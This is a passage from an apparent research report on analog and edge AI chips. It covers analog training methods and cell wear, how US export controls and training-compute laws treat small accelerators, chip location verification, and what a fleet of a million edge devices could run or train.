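where b sets how quickly the average follows the cell. Lee and colleagues found that the symmetry points of their cells moved from one cycle of pulses to the next, so a moving reference is useful. *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026) tackles the same problem with another algorithm. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) addresses the shortage of levels by using several arrays, with later arrays correcting the errors left by earlier ones.

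AGAD is fast, at an estimated 62 nanoseconds per example for a 512 by 512 grid, but it needs about three bytes of digital memory for every analog weight. That is less than the 16 bytes per weight of a common digital training setup, but three times what it takes to store an 8-bit digital weight, so an analog training chip would also need a lot of digital memory.

### How quickly the cells wear out

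Training large models changes weights billions or trillions of times, which would damage analog cells, according to IBM Research's *New algorithms open possibilities for training AI models on analog chips*. Tiki-Taka moves most of this wear to the gradient array. Rasch and colleagues counted the pulses as AGAD trained a small simulated network to read handwritten digits. The calculation below applies their pulse rates to 100 passes through 60,000 images.

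| | Gradient array | Weight array |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses per image, busiest cell | 0.5 to 4 | 0.0002 to 0.0004 |
| Pulses in the whole training run | 3 to 24 million | 1,200 to 2,400 |

The flash cells in Mythic's next chips will survive 100,000 writes. A small training pulse may cause less wear than a full write, but this limit suggests that flash would suit the weight array far better than the gradient array. If the same pulse rates applied to each of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 8B, the busiest gradient cells would receive at least 7.5 trillion pulses and the busiest weight cells at least 3 billion.

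The gradient array needs to hold a value for only about 100 to 1,000 examples, so designers could build it from capacitors, which lose their charge quickly but tolerate many more changes. This works only with AGAD, since the older versions also need a reference array that keeps its values much longer.

### Four weights in hardware, 124 million in simulation

Lee and colleagues, from IBM and the Korean university POSTECH, published the first hardware test of AGAD in September 2026. They used one 2 by 2 array for the gradients and another for the weights, and kept the intermediate store in digital memory. The task was to move the weights to chosen targets, which is much simpler than training a useful network. The final mean squared error was 0.005, or a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. The result shows that AGAD can work with cells that have only about nine levels, but it reveals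 little about how a large array would behave.

The larger physical experiments are older. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experiments in which analog memory held every main layer of the network. The largest physical one, from 2018, trained about 205,000 weights. *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory* (2020) reported training 199,000. In many of these experiments, computers or laboratory equipment outside the chip calculated the corrections or controlled the pulses.

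The largest model in the survey is a language model with 123.55 million parameters, which Wu and colleagues trained themselves. They trained it from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, entirely in simulation. Training Llama 3 8B took about 400,000 times as much arithmetic, by the usual estimate.

Wu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, and the analog versions improved with size almost as fast as the digital ones. Making a model ten times larger reduced its loss, a measure of prediction error, by about 41% on analog hardware and 42% on digital. But the analog models were worse at every size. The 30-million-parameter analog model had a perplexity of about 130, compared with 95 for the digital one. They trained each model only once, so the small difference in the rates of improvement may be due to chance.

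Training results depend heavily on the type of memory cell. In electrochemical memory (ECRAM), pulses move ions in and out of a material. When simulated on a smaller task, predicting Shakespeare's text character by character, ECRAM gave a perplexity only 2% higher than digital training in the deepest model tested. With phase-change memory, the type used in HERMES, perplexity was 2.6 times the digital figure. An analog chip that is good at inference may therefore be a poor starting point for a training chip.

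*Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) describes a better cell, a memristor (a resistor that remembers past pulses) with 14-bit precision, or 16,384 levels. A simulated array of 640 of these cells, trained to recognise handwritten digits, reached 95.3% accuracy, against about 96.1% for digital training. This result is encouraging for the cell, but the model is very small.

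### Why the largest model used hybrid training

Wu and colleagues used hybrid training instead of Tiki-Taka for the 124-million-parameter model. In hybrid training, analog arrays do the forward and backward passes, and digital circuits calculate the weight corrections. A digital buffer stores corrections too small for a single pulse until they add up to a full pulse.

They chose this because the corrections from different examples nearly cancel. If one example gives a correction of +10.0 and another gives −9.9, the correct total is 0.1. Rounding both to the nearest whole number gives 10 − 10 = 0, so the correction disappears. In a digital test, storing the weights or activations as 8-bit numbers hardly affected a small language model, but storing the gradients that way badly damaged its training. This may help explain an accuracy gap that IBM Research reported in larger networks with its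 in-memory algorithms. Gokmen said his team didn't yet understand the gap.

When Wu and colleagues applied only the 2020 hybrid training method to their language models, the loss stayed near 10.8, the level expected from random guessing among the 50,257 possible tokens. The models learned properly only after the researchers switched to AdamW, a widely used digital optimiser, matched the signals to the converters' range and changed how the weights map onto the cells.

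But the digital calculation takes away much of the benefit. The forward pass, the backward pass through the weights and the calculation of the corrections each take about a third of training's arithmetic. Even if analog circuits did the first two using no energy, the energy used for arithmetic would fall by at most two-thirds. The digital step is also slow. Rasch and colleagues estimate that the two analog passes through a 512 by 512 grid take about 80 nanoseconds and the digital update about 3,000, so the update would take up 97% of the time. More digital processors would shorten it but would use more power and chip area.

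Wu and colleagues also simulated 16-bit converters at the inputs and 9-bit ones at the outputs, without counting the converters' energy, area or delay. They say their results establish feasibility, not an efficiency advantage. Gokmen and another IBM researcher, Omobayode Fagbohungbe, worked on both this paper and the one that introduced AGAD, so IBM researchers are still pursuing both approaches.

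### Fine-tuning and learning on a device

Full training starts from random weights, while fine-tuning adjusts some or all of a trained model's weights for a new task and takes much less data. An edge device might need even less training, such as a few changes to the last layer so that a microphone recognises its owner's voice.

An early example was a memristor chip that researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing described in *Science* in 2023. It could adjust trained networks to new data on the chip itself, and its designers presented it as a step towards learning on edge devices. Three projects from 2025 continued in this direction, according to Wu and colleagues:

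- IBM's Takashi Ando and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier with 16 weights on a physical resistive-memory array. They also simulated fine-tuning an image model with 9.6 million weights.
- *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning* (2025) simulated the fine-tuning of an image model with 26.6 million weights. The model had already learned from one set of photographs on digital hardware and then had to learn only two or five new categories.
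- Martemucci and colleagues combined memristors, which hold the weights, with ferroelectric capacitors, which store frequent small corrections. Their simulations used measurements from real devices. In the larger ones, they left most of the network unchanged and trained only a final classifier with up to 256,000 weights.

Learning on the device might become a selling point for analog edge chips, because the data are already there and may be private. But digital circuits can also make small adjustments easily. The low-rank adapter in the Taalas example has 131,000 weights for one layer, which would fit in 131 kilobytes of ordinary memory at 8 bits each. An analog inference chip could keep such an adapter in digital memory and leave its main weights fixed, so it wouldn't need to train its analog cells.

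### What would put training first

The physical case for starting with inference would be seriously weakened if an analog chip trained a model of about 100 million weights from scratch to the same quality as digital training. That is roughly 500 times as many weights as in the largest physical experiment in the survey. The chip would have to include the circuits that calculate and apply the corrections, and the whole system, including converters and digital memory, would have to use less energy than a GPU doing the same job.

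The prediction about markets would still hold unless customers placed repeat orders for analog training hardware before they did so for analog inference chips. That is possible in principle, since Mythic has shipped inference chips but shown little evidence of repeat orders. IBM is much further from selling anything, because even its plans to train small models depend on suitable analog hardware becoming available. If IBM succeeded, its most likely customers would be data centres, where companies do most large-scale training, so its success would also count against the prediction that the edge comes first. A successful edge chip that only fine-tunes models would overturn neither prediction, because those models would still have been trained digitally first.

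## How chip export controls and training-compute laws treat edge hardware

Governments can try to oversee AI through its data, algorithms, trained models or chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) favours overseeing chips because the other three are easy to copy. The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips, while the European Union, California and New York place duties on companies that train models with large amounts of computing power. Lawmakers wrote both kinds of rule with data centres in mind, so how the rules treat edge hardware is relevant mainly to the claim that capability on small devices is harder to track.

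### Four properties of computing power, applied to a small chip

Sastry and colleagues say computing power is useful to regulators because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. By "AI chips" they mean high-end chips for data centres, so they don't claim that all four properties hold for edge chips, such as those in cameras.

Large AI systems are detectable because they often need thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. A thousand H100s use up to 700 kilowatts, not counting cooling. EnCharge's laptop card uses 8.25 watts and BrainChip's AKD1500 uses less than a third of a watt, too little for an electricity company to notice.

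A physical chip is excludable because the seller can refuse to hand it over. This is also true of small chips, but only until they are sold, and refusal is harder to enforce when shops sell a Hailo-8 board for $110. A cloud provider can cut off a customer who rents a GPU, whereas the owner of a laptop card can keep using it without anyone's permission.

Makers of small chips publish peak speeds, but these are a poor guide to what some of the chips can do, because an event-driven chip skips most of its work and an analog chip has no exact precision.

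A few companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns. Chips with coarser patterns don't need this lithography, and many more factories can make them. But new types of chip can have their own bottlenecks. Mythic's next chips, for example, depend on a flash cell from one supplier, Microchip.

The gap in these controls for edge hardware is largely deliberate. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving out small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy, though they accept that small specialised models could also be dangerous, for example in military use.

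### The EN100 under the US export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists controlled AI chips under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090. It measures them by total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions. Datasheets count each multiply-add as two operations, so TPP is TOPS multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. If the EN100's 200 TOPS are at 8 bits, its TPP is 200 × 8 = 1,600.

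BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This test stops buyers from avoiding the rule by combining many small, powerful chips. The table applies the thresholds in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) to the EN100.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density | Would a TPP of 1,600 meet it? |
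|---|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any | no |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | yes, if the chip is no larger than 270 mm² |
| b.1 | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | no |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | yes, if the chip is between 270 and 500 mm² |

The EN100 is exactly at the lowest TPP threshold, and it would probably meet one of the two density tests because its chip is probably smaller than 500 mm². A square chip of that area would be 22.4 millimetres wide, and most M.2 cards are only 22 millimetres wide. But BIS counts only the area of dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in most processes at about 16 nanometres and below. If EnCharge uses an older, planar process, the counted area is zero and the density is undefined. BIS doesn't address this case, but the sensible reading is that only the 4,800 TPP threshold applies.

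BIS excludes from 3A090 any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker doesn't design or market for data centres. EnCharge sells the EN100 for laptops and workstations, so the M.2 laptop card should be excluded. The company hasn't published the number format behind the card's 200 TOPS, but even at 16 bits the TPP would be 3,200, which is below the limit.

EnCharge's workstation card has four chips and about 1,000 TOPS, which would give it a TPP of about 8,000 at 8 bits. But BIS calculates TPP for each integrated circuit, not each card, so four separately packaged chips would have a TPP of about 2,000 each and remain outside the rule. If EnCharge put all four in one package that BIS treated as a single circuit, their combined TPP would exceed the 4,800 threshold.

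The exclusion depends on how a chip is marketed, so the EN100 could become a controlled chip if EnCharge began selling it to data centres. IBM's NorthPole would probably remain uncontrolled even if it were sold to them. Its designers rate a rack of 288 cards at 115 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, or about 400 TOPS per chip, which also gives a TPP of 1,600. But NorthPole covers about 800 mm², so its performance density is 2, below both thresholds that apply at that TPP.

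This gives makers of compact chips a small reason to start with edge products, which they can export with less paperwork. Companies are unlikely to base their strategy on it, because 3A090 doesn't affect sales within the United States or to most of its allies.

### What BIS changed in November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, mainly changed who needs a licence. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that face licence requirements, with an exception for companies based in the United States. None of the main changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) alters the performance thresholds.

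BIS also added a licence requirement for exporters that know a data centre will give companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, at 16,000 TPP each. Reaching the same total would take 7,500 EN100s, but the control covers only chips and computers under 3A090 and related entries, so cards outside those entries wouldn't trigger it.

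BIS says it wants to restrict computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so a chip that can only do inference gets no exemption. A powerful inference chip for data centres faces the same limits as a GPU. Export law treats edge chips more lightly than data-centre chips.

TPP is also a weak measure of inference performance. An EN100 has a tenth of an H100's TPP but only about a fiftieth of its memory bandwidth, which is the usual limit on single-user decode. BIS controls some memory separately, but only high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre. The EN100's memory delivers 68 GB per second, so it would exceed that threshold only if it occupied less than 34 mm², and ordinary memory packages of that speed are far larger.

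Chips that do not meet the 3A090 thresholds still face some controls. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes a weaker entry, 3A991.p, for other chips with 8 TOPS or more. Before BIS adjusted it in 2023, this entry would have covered the EN100, the Hailo-8 and Mythic's M1076, but not the AKD1500, which performs about 1 TOPS. The entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which require licences for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. Separate rules on military users and sanctioned companies can block sales elsewhere.

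### How lower precision can raise TPP

If a chip works at several precisions, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP. On many digital chips, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so the TPP stays the same. On an analog array that multiplies one bit at a time, halving the number of bits leaves a quarter as many one-bit products, which can quadruple the speed and so double the TPP.

The table shows what this would mean for an array that performs 200 TOPS at 8 bits and can use its full capacity at every precision. Naveen Verma's group has published a design that can handle different precisions this way, but EnCharge hasn't said that the EN100 can.

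| Bits in each weight and input | One-bit products per multiplication | Speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 200 TOPS | 1,600 |
| 4 | 16 | 800 TOPS | 3,200 |
| 2 | 4 | 3,200 TOPS | 6,400 |
| 1 | 1 | 12,800 TOPS | 12,800 |

At 2 bits, the chip would exceed 4,800 and lose the exclusion for products outside data centres. Its exporter might then be able to use a licence exception for such products, after notifying BIS where necessary. A circuit that always handles four bits at a time, like the one Chen and colleagues emulated, would reach at most 3,200. A maker of edge chips could therefore avoid the threshold by leaving out the lowest-precision modes, which are of little use for language models.

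### Whether the wording reaches analog and optical arithmetic

Both main paragraphs of 3A090 cover integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units", so a chip with no digital processing would fall outside them. The EN100, Mythic's chips and Neurophos's planned processor all meet that condition because they combine analog or optical arithmetic with digital units.

It is less clear whether the analog part counts towards the TPP. The more natural reading is that it does, because BIS adds up performance over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without repeating the word "digital", and lists neural processors and in-memory processors among its examples. But a company could argue that "processing units" refers back to the digital ones named at the start.

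BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first version of the rule, covered analog units in a separate paragraph that multiplied their TOPS by 8, whatever their actual precision. A technical note listed memristors, photonics and spiking units as examples. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the 2022 paragraphs with what it calls "simplified control paragraphs", which are less clear about analog chips. BIS probably didn't intend to exempt these chips, since it kept in-memory processors on its list.

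BIS now calculates total processing performance (TPP) using the bit length of the larger input to each multiplication, but a flash cell has no fixed number of bits. Multiplying by 8 also avoided this problem. Mythic's M1076 has a TPP of 200 at 8-bit precision and 125 at 5-bit precision. Both are far below the thresholds, so the choice makes no difference here.

Whether the optical core's operations count towards TPP could decide whether Neurophos needs export licences. Its planned Tulkas T100 would perform 470,000 TOPS with 4-bit numbers, a TPP of 1.88 million. That is about 390 times the 4,800 threshold, and seven of the chips would exceed the 12 million limit for remote access. If only the digital circuits around the optical core counted, the TPP would be much lower. Neurophos would be unwise to rely on this reading, because BIS wants to restrict chips this powerful and can rewrite the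 entry quickly.

Q.ANT's processor is hard to classify for a different reason. It specialises in nonlinear functions, while TPP counts multiply-adds. Its current card performs 8 billion operations per second, which would give a TPP of only 0.13 even if every operation counted as a 16-bit one. A much faster chip of this type could be useful for AI and still have a low TPP.

### Older entries for neural and optical computers

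US export lists named neural and optical hardware long before BIS introduced TPP. ECCN 4A004 covers neural and optical computers and has no minimum speed, so in principle it could reach a very small device. *Classification Details*, an online guide to the US control list, gives the reasons for this control as national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism.

The definitions of neural and optical computers are narrow, however. A neural computer must be able to change the weights or number of its connections in hardware, based on earlier data. A chip that only runs a finished model doesn't do this. Loihi 2 and some Akida chips come closer to the definition because they can learn on the device, even if their owners never use that feature. An optical computer must have logic elements made of directly coupled optical devices. Neurophos and Q.ANT systems may not qualify because they convert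 signals back to electronic form between steps.

ECCN 3A001 covers individual circuits. An early-2000s copy of the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* already includes neural-network and optical circuits. One paragraph controls them if their makers rate them for use above 125°C, below −55°C or over the full range between them. It exempts circuits for civilian cars and trains, but a neural chip ordered by a defence supplier with a full military temperature rating could be controlled even if it were very slow.

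Another paragraph of 3A001 lists neural-network integrated circuits without defining them or setting a performance limit. Read literally, it could cover almost every AI accelerator, including the one in an ordinary phone. BIS probably does not read it that way, because it would then have had little need for the detailed thresholds in 3A090. Still, a small company with a neuromorphic chip would be sensible to ask BIS for a formal classification before exporting it.

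### Chips from older manufacturing processes

Controls on advanced manufacturing apply mainly to logic chips from processes of 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or with non-planar transistors. A company that manufactures or packages such a chip must presume that 3A090.a applies and that the chip is for data centres, unless it can show otherwise. Several unconventional chips use older processes:

| Chip | Process | Subject to the presumption? |
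|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1076 | 40 nm | no |
| BrainChip AKD1500 | 22 nm | no |
| IBM HERMES | 14 nm | yes |
| IBM NorthPole | 12 nm | yes |

Mythic and BrainChip therefore avoid this presumption, but a chip made at 40 nanometres would still fall under 3A090 if its TPP reached 4,800. Reaching that limit would take the combined speed of 24 M1076s in one chip, so it is far away at present. An optical processor could come much closer, since its speed doesn't depend on the smallest transistors.

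The manufacturer of a small chip used to be able to overcome the presumption easily. Under the 2025 rule, it could show that the packaged chip contained fewer than 30 billion transistors, if the manufacturer or an approved company did the packaging. For example, a 100 mm² chip with 30 million transistors per square millimetre has 3 billion. The manufacturer could also rely on a datasheet from a chip designer that BIS had approved or authorised.

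BIS narrowed these options in November 2026 for designers from certain countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers based outside Taiwan and two groups of mostly allied countries can't qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. It singles out Israel, where Hailo, the designer of the Hailo-8, is based. If Hailo lacked approval and used a process covered by the rule, its manufacturer could need a licence even for an accelerator with a TPP of only about 208.

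The 2022 US rule restricted equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced logic, but left most production on older processes (28 nanometres and above) unrestricted. A Chinese company could therefore make a flash-based analog chip like Mythic's in China, so export limits on such chips are less effective than limits on the best GPUs. China would still need the designs and a way to deal with noise and drift.

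Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Match Act, a bill before Congress, would further restrict chipmaking tools for China and require suppliers to get US permission before servicing restricted tools. Factories use some of the same lithography machines for 28-nanometre processes as for finer patterns, so the bill could also affect older processes.

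### Training-compute thresholds

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count the operations used to train a model, not those users later perform when running it. An EN100 running at its full 200 TOPS for a year would perform about 6.3 × 10²¹ operations, nearly 1% of the number used to train Llama 3 8B, but none of them would count toward the laws' thresholds.

| Law | Threshold in training operations | Llama 3 8B, at 7.2 × 10²³ |
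|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model (European Commission guideline) | more than 10²³ | about 7 times the threshold |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk (Article 51) | more than 10²⁵ | about a fourteenth |
| California SB 53, frontier model | more than 10²⁶ | less than a hundredth |
| New York RAISE Act, frontier model | more than 10²⁶ | less than a hundredth |

The first EU threshold is only a guide to which models are general-purpose, and it applies to models that generate text, speech, images or video. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained them and respect copyright law, with some exemptions for open-weight models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

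California applies its heaviest duties to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law in 2025, then amended it to follow California's more closely. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The duties apply to the developer wherever the model runs. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would cross 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for the EU's strictest rules, at about 111 billion weights. At 4 bits each, those weights occupy 56 GB, which is too much for EnCharge's M.2 card but fits on its 128 GB workstation card. A model covered by those rules could therefore run on edge hardware. If people had downloaded the weights, the developer would know little about what they did with them.

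Small models rarely reach the thresholds. A model with 8 billion weights would need about 208 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, nearly 14 times as many as Llama 3 8B was trained on. Distilling a larger model into one with 3 billion weights, using one trillion training tokens, takes 1.8 × 10²² operations to train the smaller model, which is also far below every threshold in the table.

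The EU partly accounts for distillation by including the computing used to produce synthetic training data in a model's training total. This is the main exception to the rule that inference doesn't count, so if a developer used edge devices to generate training data for a new model, that work could count towards the model's total. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

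Adapting a finished model to unusual hardware adds very little training compute. IBM used roughly 8 × 10²⁰ operations to retrain its 8-billion-weight model for NorthPole. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 8B, a third would be 2.4 × 10²³ operations, about 300 times what IBM used. A chip company could therefore retrain a model to tolerate analog noise without taking on those duties.

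A developer who trained a model on analog hardware might argue that the training involved no operations in the legal sense. The EU counts floating-point operations and California counts integer or floating-point ones, but an analog array adds charges or currents. The argument looks weak in Europe, because the Commission lets developers estimate the total from the model's size and training data, which gives the same answer on any hardware. Regulators don't have to settle this soon, since the largest physical experiments have about 200,000 weights.

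The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including how many users it has. A small model that ran on a very large number of phones might qualify. Of the three laws, this one comes closest to regulating a capability because it is widespread, but the duties would fall on the model's developer, not on the chip maker or the phone's owner.

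### Location verification

As of 4 December 2026, no US law requires AI chips to verify their location. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which House members introduced in May 2025. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have since agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it still has to pass this one, and the president has to sign it.

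Supporters want the law because of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Regulators were already watching these large, expensive chips, so the estimate is no evidence that anyone could keep count of small ones.

The proposed Chip Security Act has become more flexible. In August 2025, the House Rules Committee (2025) posted an amendment that would have required each covered chip to permit location verification before export. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the committee approved in March. Within a year of the law's passage, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that shows whether chips have gone to forbidden destinations, and regular on-site inspections would be enough. Rehman objects that owners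 could move smuggled chips before an expected visit, and suggests random inspections instead.

Verifying a chip's location over a network usually depends on timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

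NVIDIA has started doing something similar without waiting for a law. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the company will require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks what chips they have and where. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

The bill applies to chips and computers under 3A090 and related entries, so it would leave out the EN100 as EnCharge now sells it, and all the smaller chips in the cases. Extending the bill to these chips would be difficult because each would need its own secret key and a network connection, and a battery-powered sensor sleeps most of the time and may never go online. Location is also weaker evidence of smuggling for devices that people carry across borders. If a GPU moves from a data centre in Malaysia to one in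 China, it has probably been smuggled, but someone may have taken a laptop between the two countries on a business trip.

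## One million edge accelerators: what would be hard to track

Export controls and training thresholds mostly don't cover small inference devices. To judge how much that matters, suppose private owners held one million devices with the ratings of EnCharge's EN100 laptop card: 200 TOPS, 32 GB of memory, 68 GB per second of bandwidth and 8.25 watts. EnCharge has not published shipment figures, so the one million is an assumption. The example is relevant only to the claim that capability spread over many small devices is harder to track.

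### How many GPUs the fleet equals

Accelerators are usually compared with NVIDIA's H100. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists 16 H100s with 31,680 TOPS at 8 bits and 1,280 GB of memory, or 1,980 TOPS and 80 GB each. The TOPS figure is the dense rating. NVIDIA's headline figure is twice as high because it applies when half the weights are zero and the chip skips them.

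| | One EN100 | One million EN100s | One H100 | H100s that equal the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 200 TOPS | 200 million TOPS | 1,980 TOPS | about 101,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 68 GB/s | 68 million GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | about 20,300 |
| Memory capacity | 32 GB | 32 million GB | 80 GB | 400,000 |
| Maximum power | 8.25 W | 8.25 MW | 700 W | about 11,800 |

The arithmetic row assumes EnCharge's 200 TOPS are at 8 bits, which the company hasn't confirmed. If they are at 4 bits, the fleet would equal only 25,000 to 50,000 H100s, depending on how the chip's speed changes with precision.

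The arithmetic and bandwidth counts differ by a factor of five because the EN100 has more arithmetic capacity relative to its memory bandwidth than the H100 does. An EN100 can perform about 2,900 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and an H100 about 590. EnCharge combined very efficient arithmetic with low-power memory of the kind phones use, whereas NVIDIA surrounds its processor with expensive high-bandwidth memory. The arithmetic count of 100,000 is fairer for work that reuses each weight many times, such as recognising images or reading long prompts, while the bandwidth count of 20,000 is fairer for writing answers one token at a time.

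Even the figure of 20,000 overstates the fleet's capacity if each owner runs only one conversation at a time. With a 7-billion-weight model at 8 bits, a card produces at most 9.7 tokens per second, so a million cards produce at most 9.7 million. By the same kind of estimate, an H100 serving 32 users at once can produce about 10,500 tokens per second, so roughly 920 H100s would match the whole fleet. Owners could close most of this gap only by running dozens of conversations at once on every card.

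The fleet is also small compared with current production. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equal to 2 million H100s. The million edge devices have less combined peak arithmetic performance than five days of those shipments.

The EN100 stands out for its low power use. The 101,000 H100s would draw about 71 megawatts, over eight times as much as the EN100 fleet. The EN100 had only a fourfold advantage in the comparison with Katti and colleagues' H100 figure, apparently because that figure uses NVIDIA's doubled rating.

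### What one device could run

At 4 bits per weight, 32 GB could hold 64 billion weights, but the key-value cache and other working data also need room, so the limit is about 60 billion. A dense model uses every weight for every token, so at that size the card has to read 30 GB per token. At 68 GB/s, it can produce at most about 2.3 tokens per second, and a 300-token answer would take over two minutes.

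A mixture-of-experts model suits the card much better. It divides most of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. *Local Models Within Reach* describes Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model from Alibaba that stores 35 billion weights but uses 3 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight, the model occupies 17.5 GB and the card reads about 1.5 GB per token, so the EN100's bandwidth would allow up to 45 tokens per second. At that speed the model would be usable for conversation, provided the analog arithmetic doesn't reduce its accuracy too much.

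The largest open-weight models don't fit on one edge accelerator. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts their weights at around 1 TB. That would fill 32 EN100 laptop cards or eight of EnCharge's 128 GB workstation cards. The eight workstation cards would draw only 320 watts and could sit in one or two computers, so for the most capable open models, a few dozen chips in one room matter more than a million chips in separate homes.

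Owners could in principle link their cards over the internet instead, but responses would be slow. If a model's layers were split across 32 cards in different homes, and each link took 100 milliseconds, every token would take about 3.2 seconds to pass through them all. The group could still serve many people at once.

### How far consumer hardware trails the frontier

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on one top gaming GPU performed as well as frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its example, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, then cost under $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory, the same as an EN100, so models that fit on it also fit on an EN100. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

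That is the newest consumer-hardware estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, and it is over a year old. The group's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough update. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Alibaba's hosted version of the 35-billion-weight Qwen model, released in February 2026, scores 144.9. Epoch AI's table of frontier models shows that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 by the end of March 2025. The gap is about 11 months, which is within the older estimate's range. But the Qwen score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151, so the lag could be anywhere from a few months to about 14 months. Compressing the model to 4 bits might also lower its score a little.

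The best open-weight models are closer to the frontier when their size is not limited. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. For cybersecurity skills, an October estimate put the lag at 6 to 7 months. These figures describe models that may need 1 TB of memory, so the four-month lag does not apply to models that run on a laptop.

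The lag also means a device becomes more capable after its owner buys it. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a community article that Hugging Face published in May 2026, tracks the best open-weight model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark, rose from 10 to 47 in two years, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months. That reads too much into an index, but the improvement is large. A one-time count of devices that assessed them with that year's models would soon underestimate what they can do.

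GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index in September 2026. If the lag stays at 6 to 12 months, a 32 GB device will match it between March and September 2027. Small models might not keep up, especially if frontier models increasingly depend on long reasoning that small devices do too slowly.

### Why the fleet could not simply train together

On paper, the fleet could train a frontier model within days. At 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, it would take about 14 hours to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and just under four days to reach 6.6 × 10²⁵, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. These figures assume that an inference card can do training arithmetic at full speed, which EnCharge doesn't claim. Even if the cards could do this, the fleet would have other problems.

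Memory is the most basic constraint. At the usual 16 bytes per weight for training, 32 GB holds a model of 2 billion weights, before counting activations. Training a model that small with 10²⁵ operations would take 10²⁵ / (6 × 2 × 10⁹), or about 830 trillion, tokens. Rahman notes that even tens of trillions of unique tokens are more than developers have so far assembled from the open web. Most of the fleet's operations would therefore go to training a model on repeated text that it is too small to benefit from.

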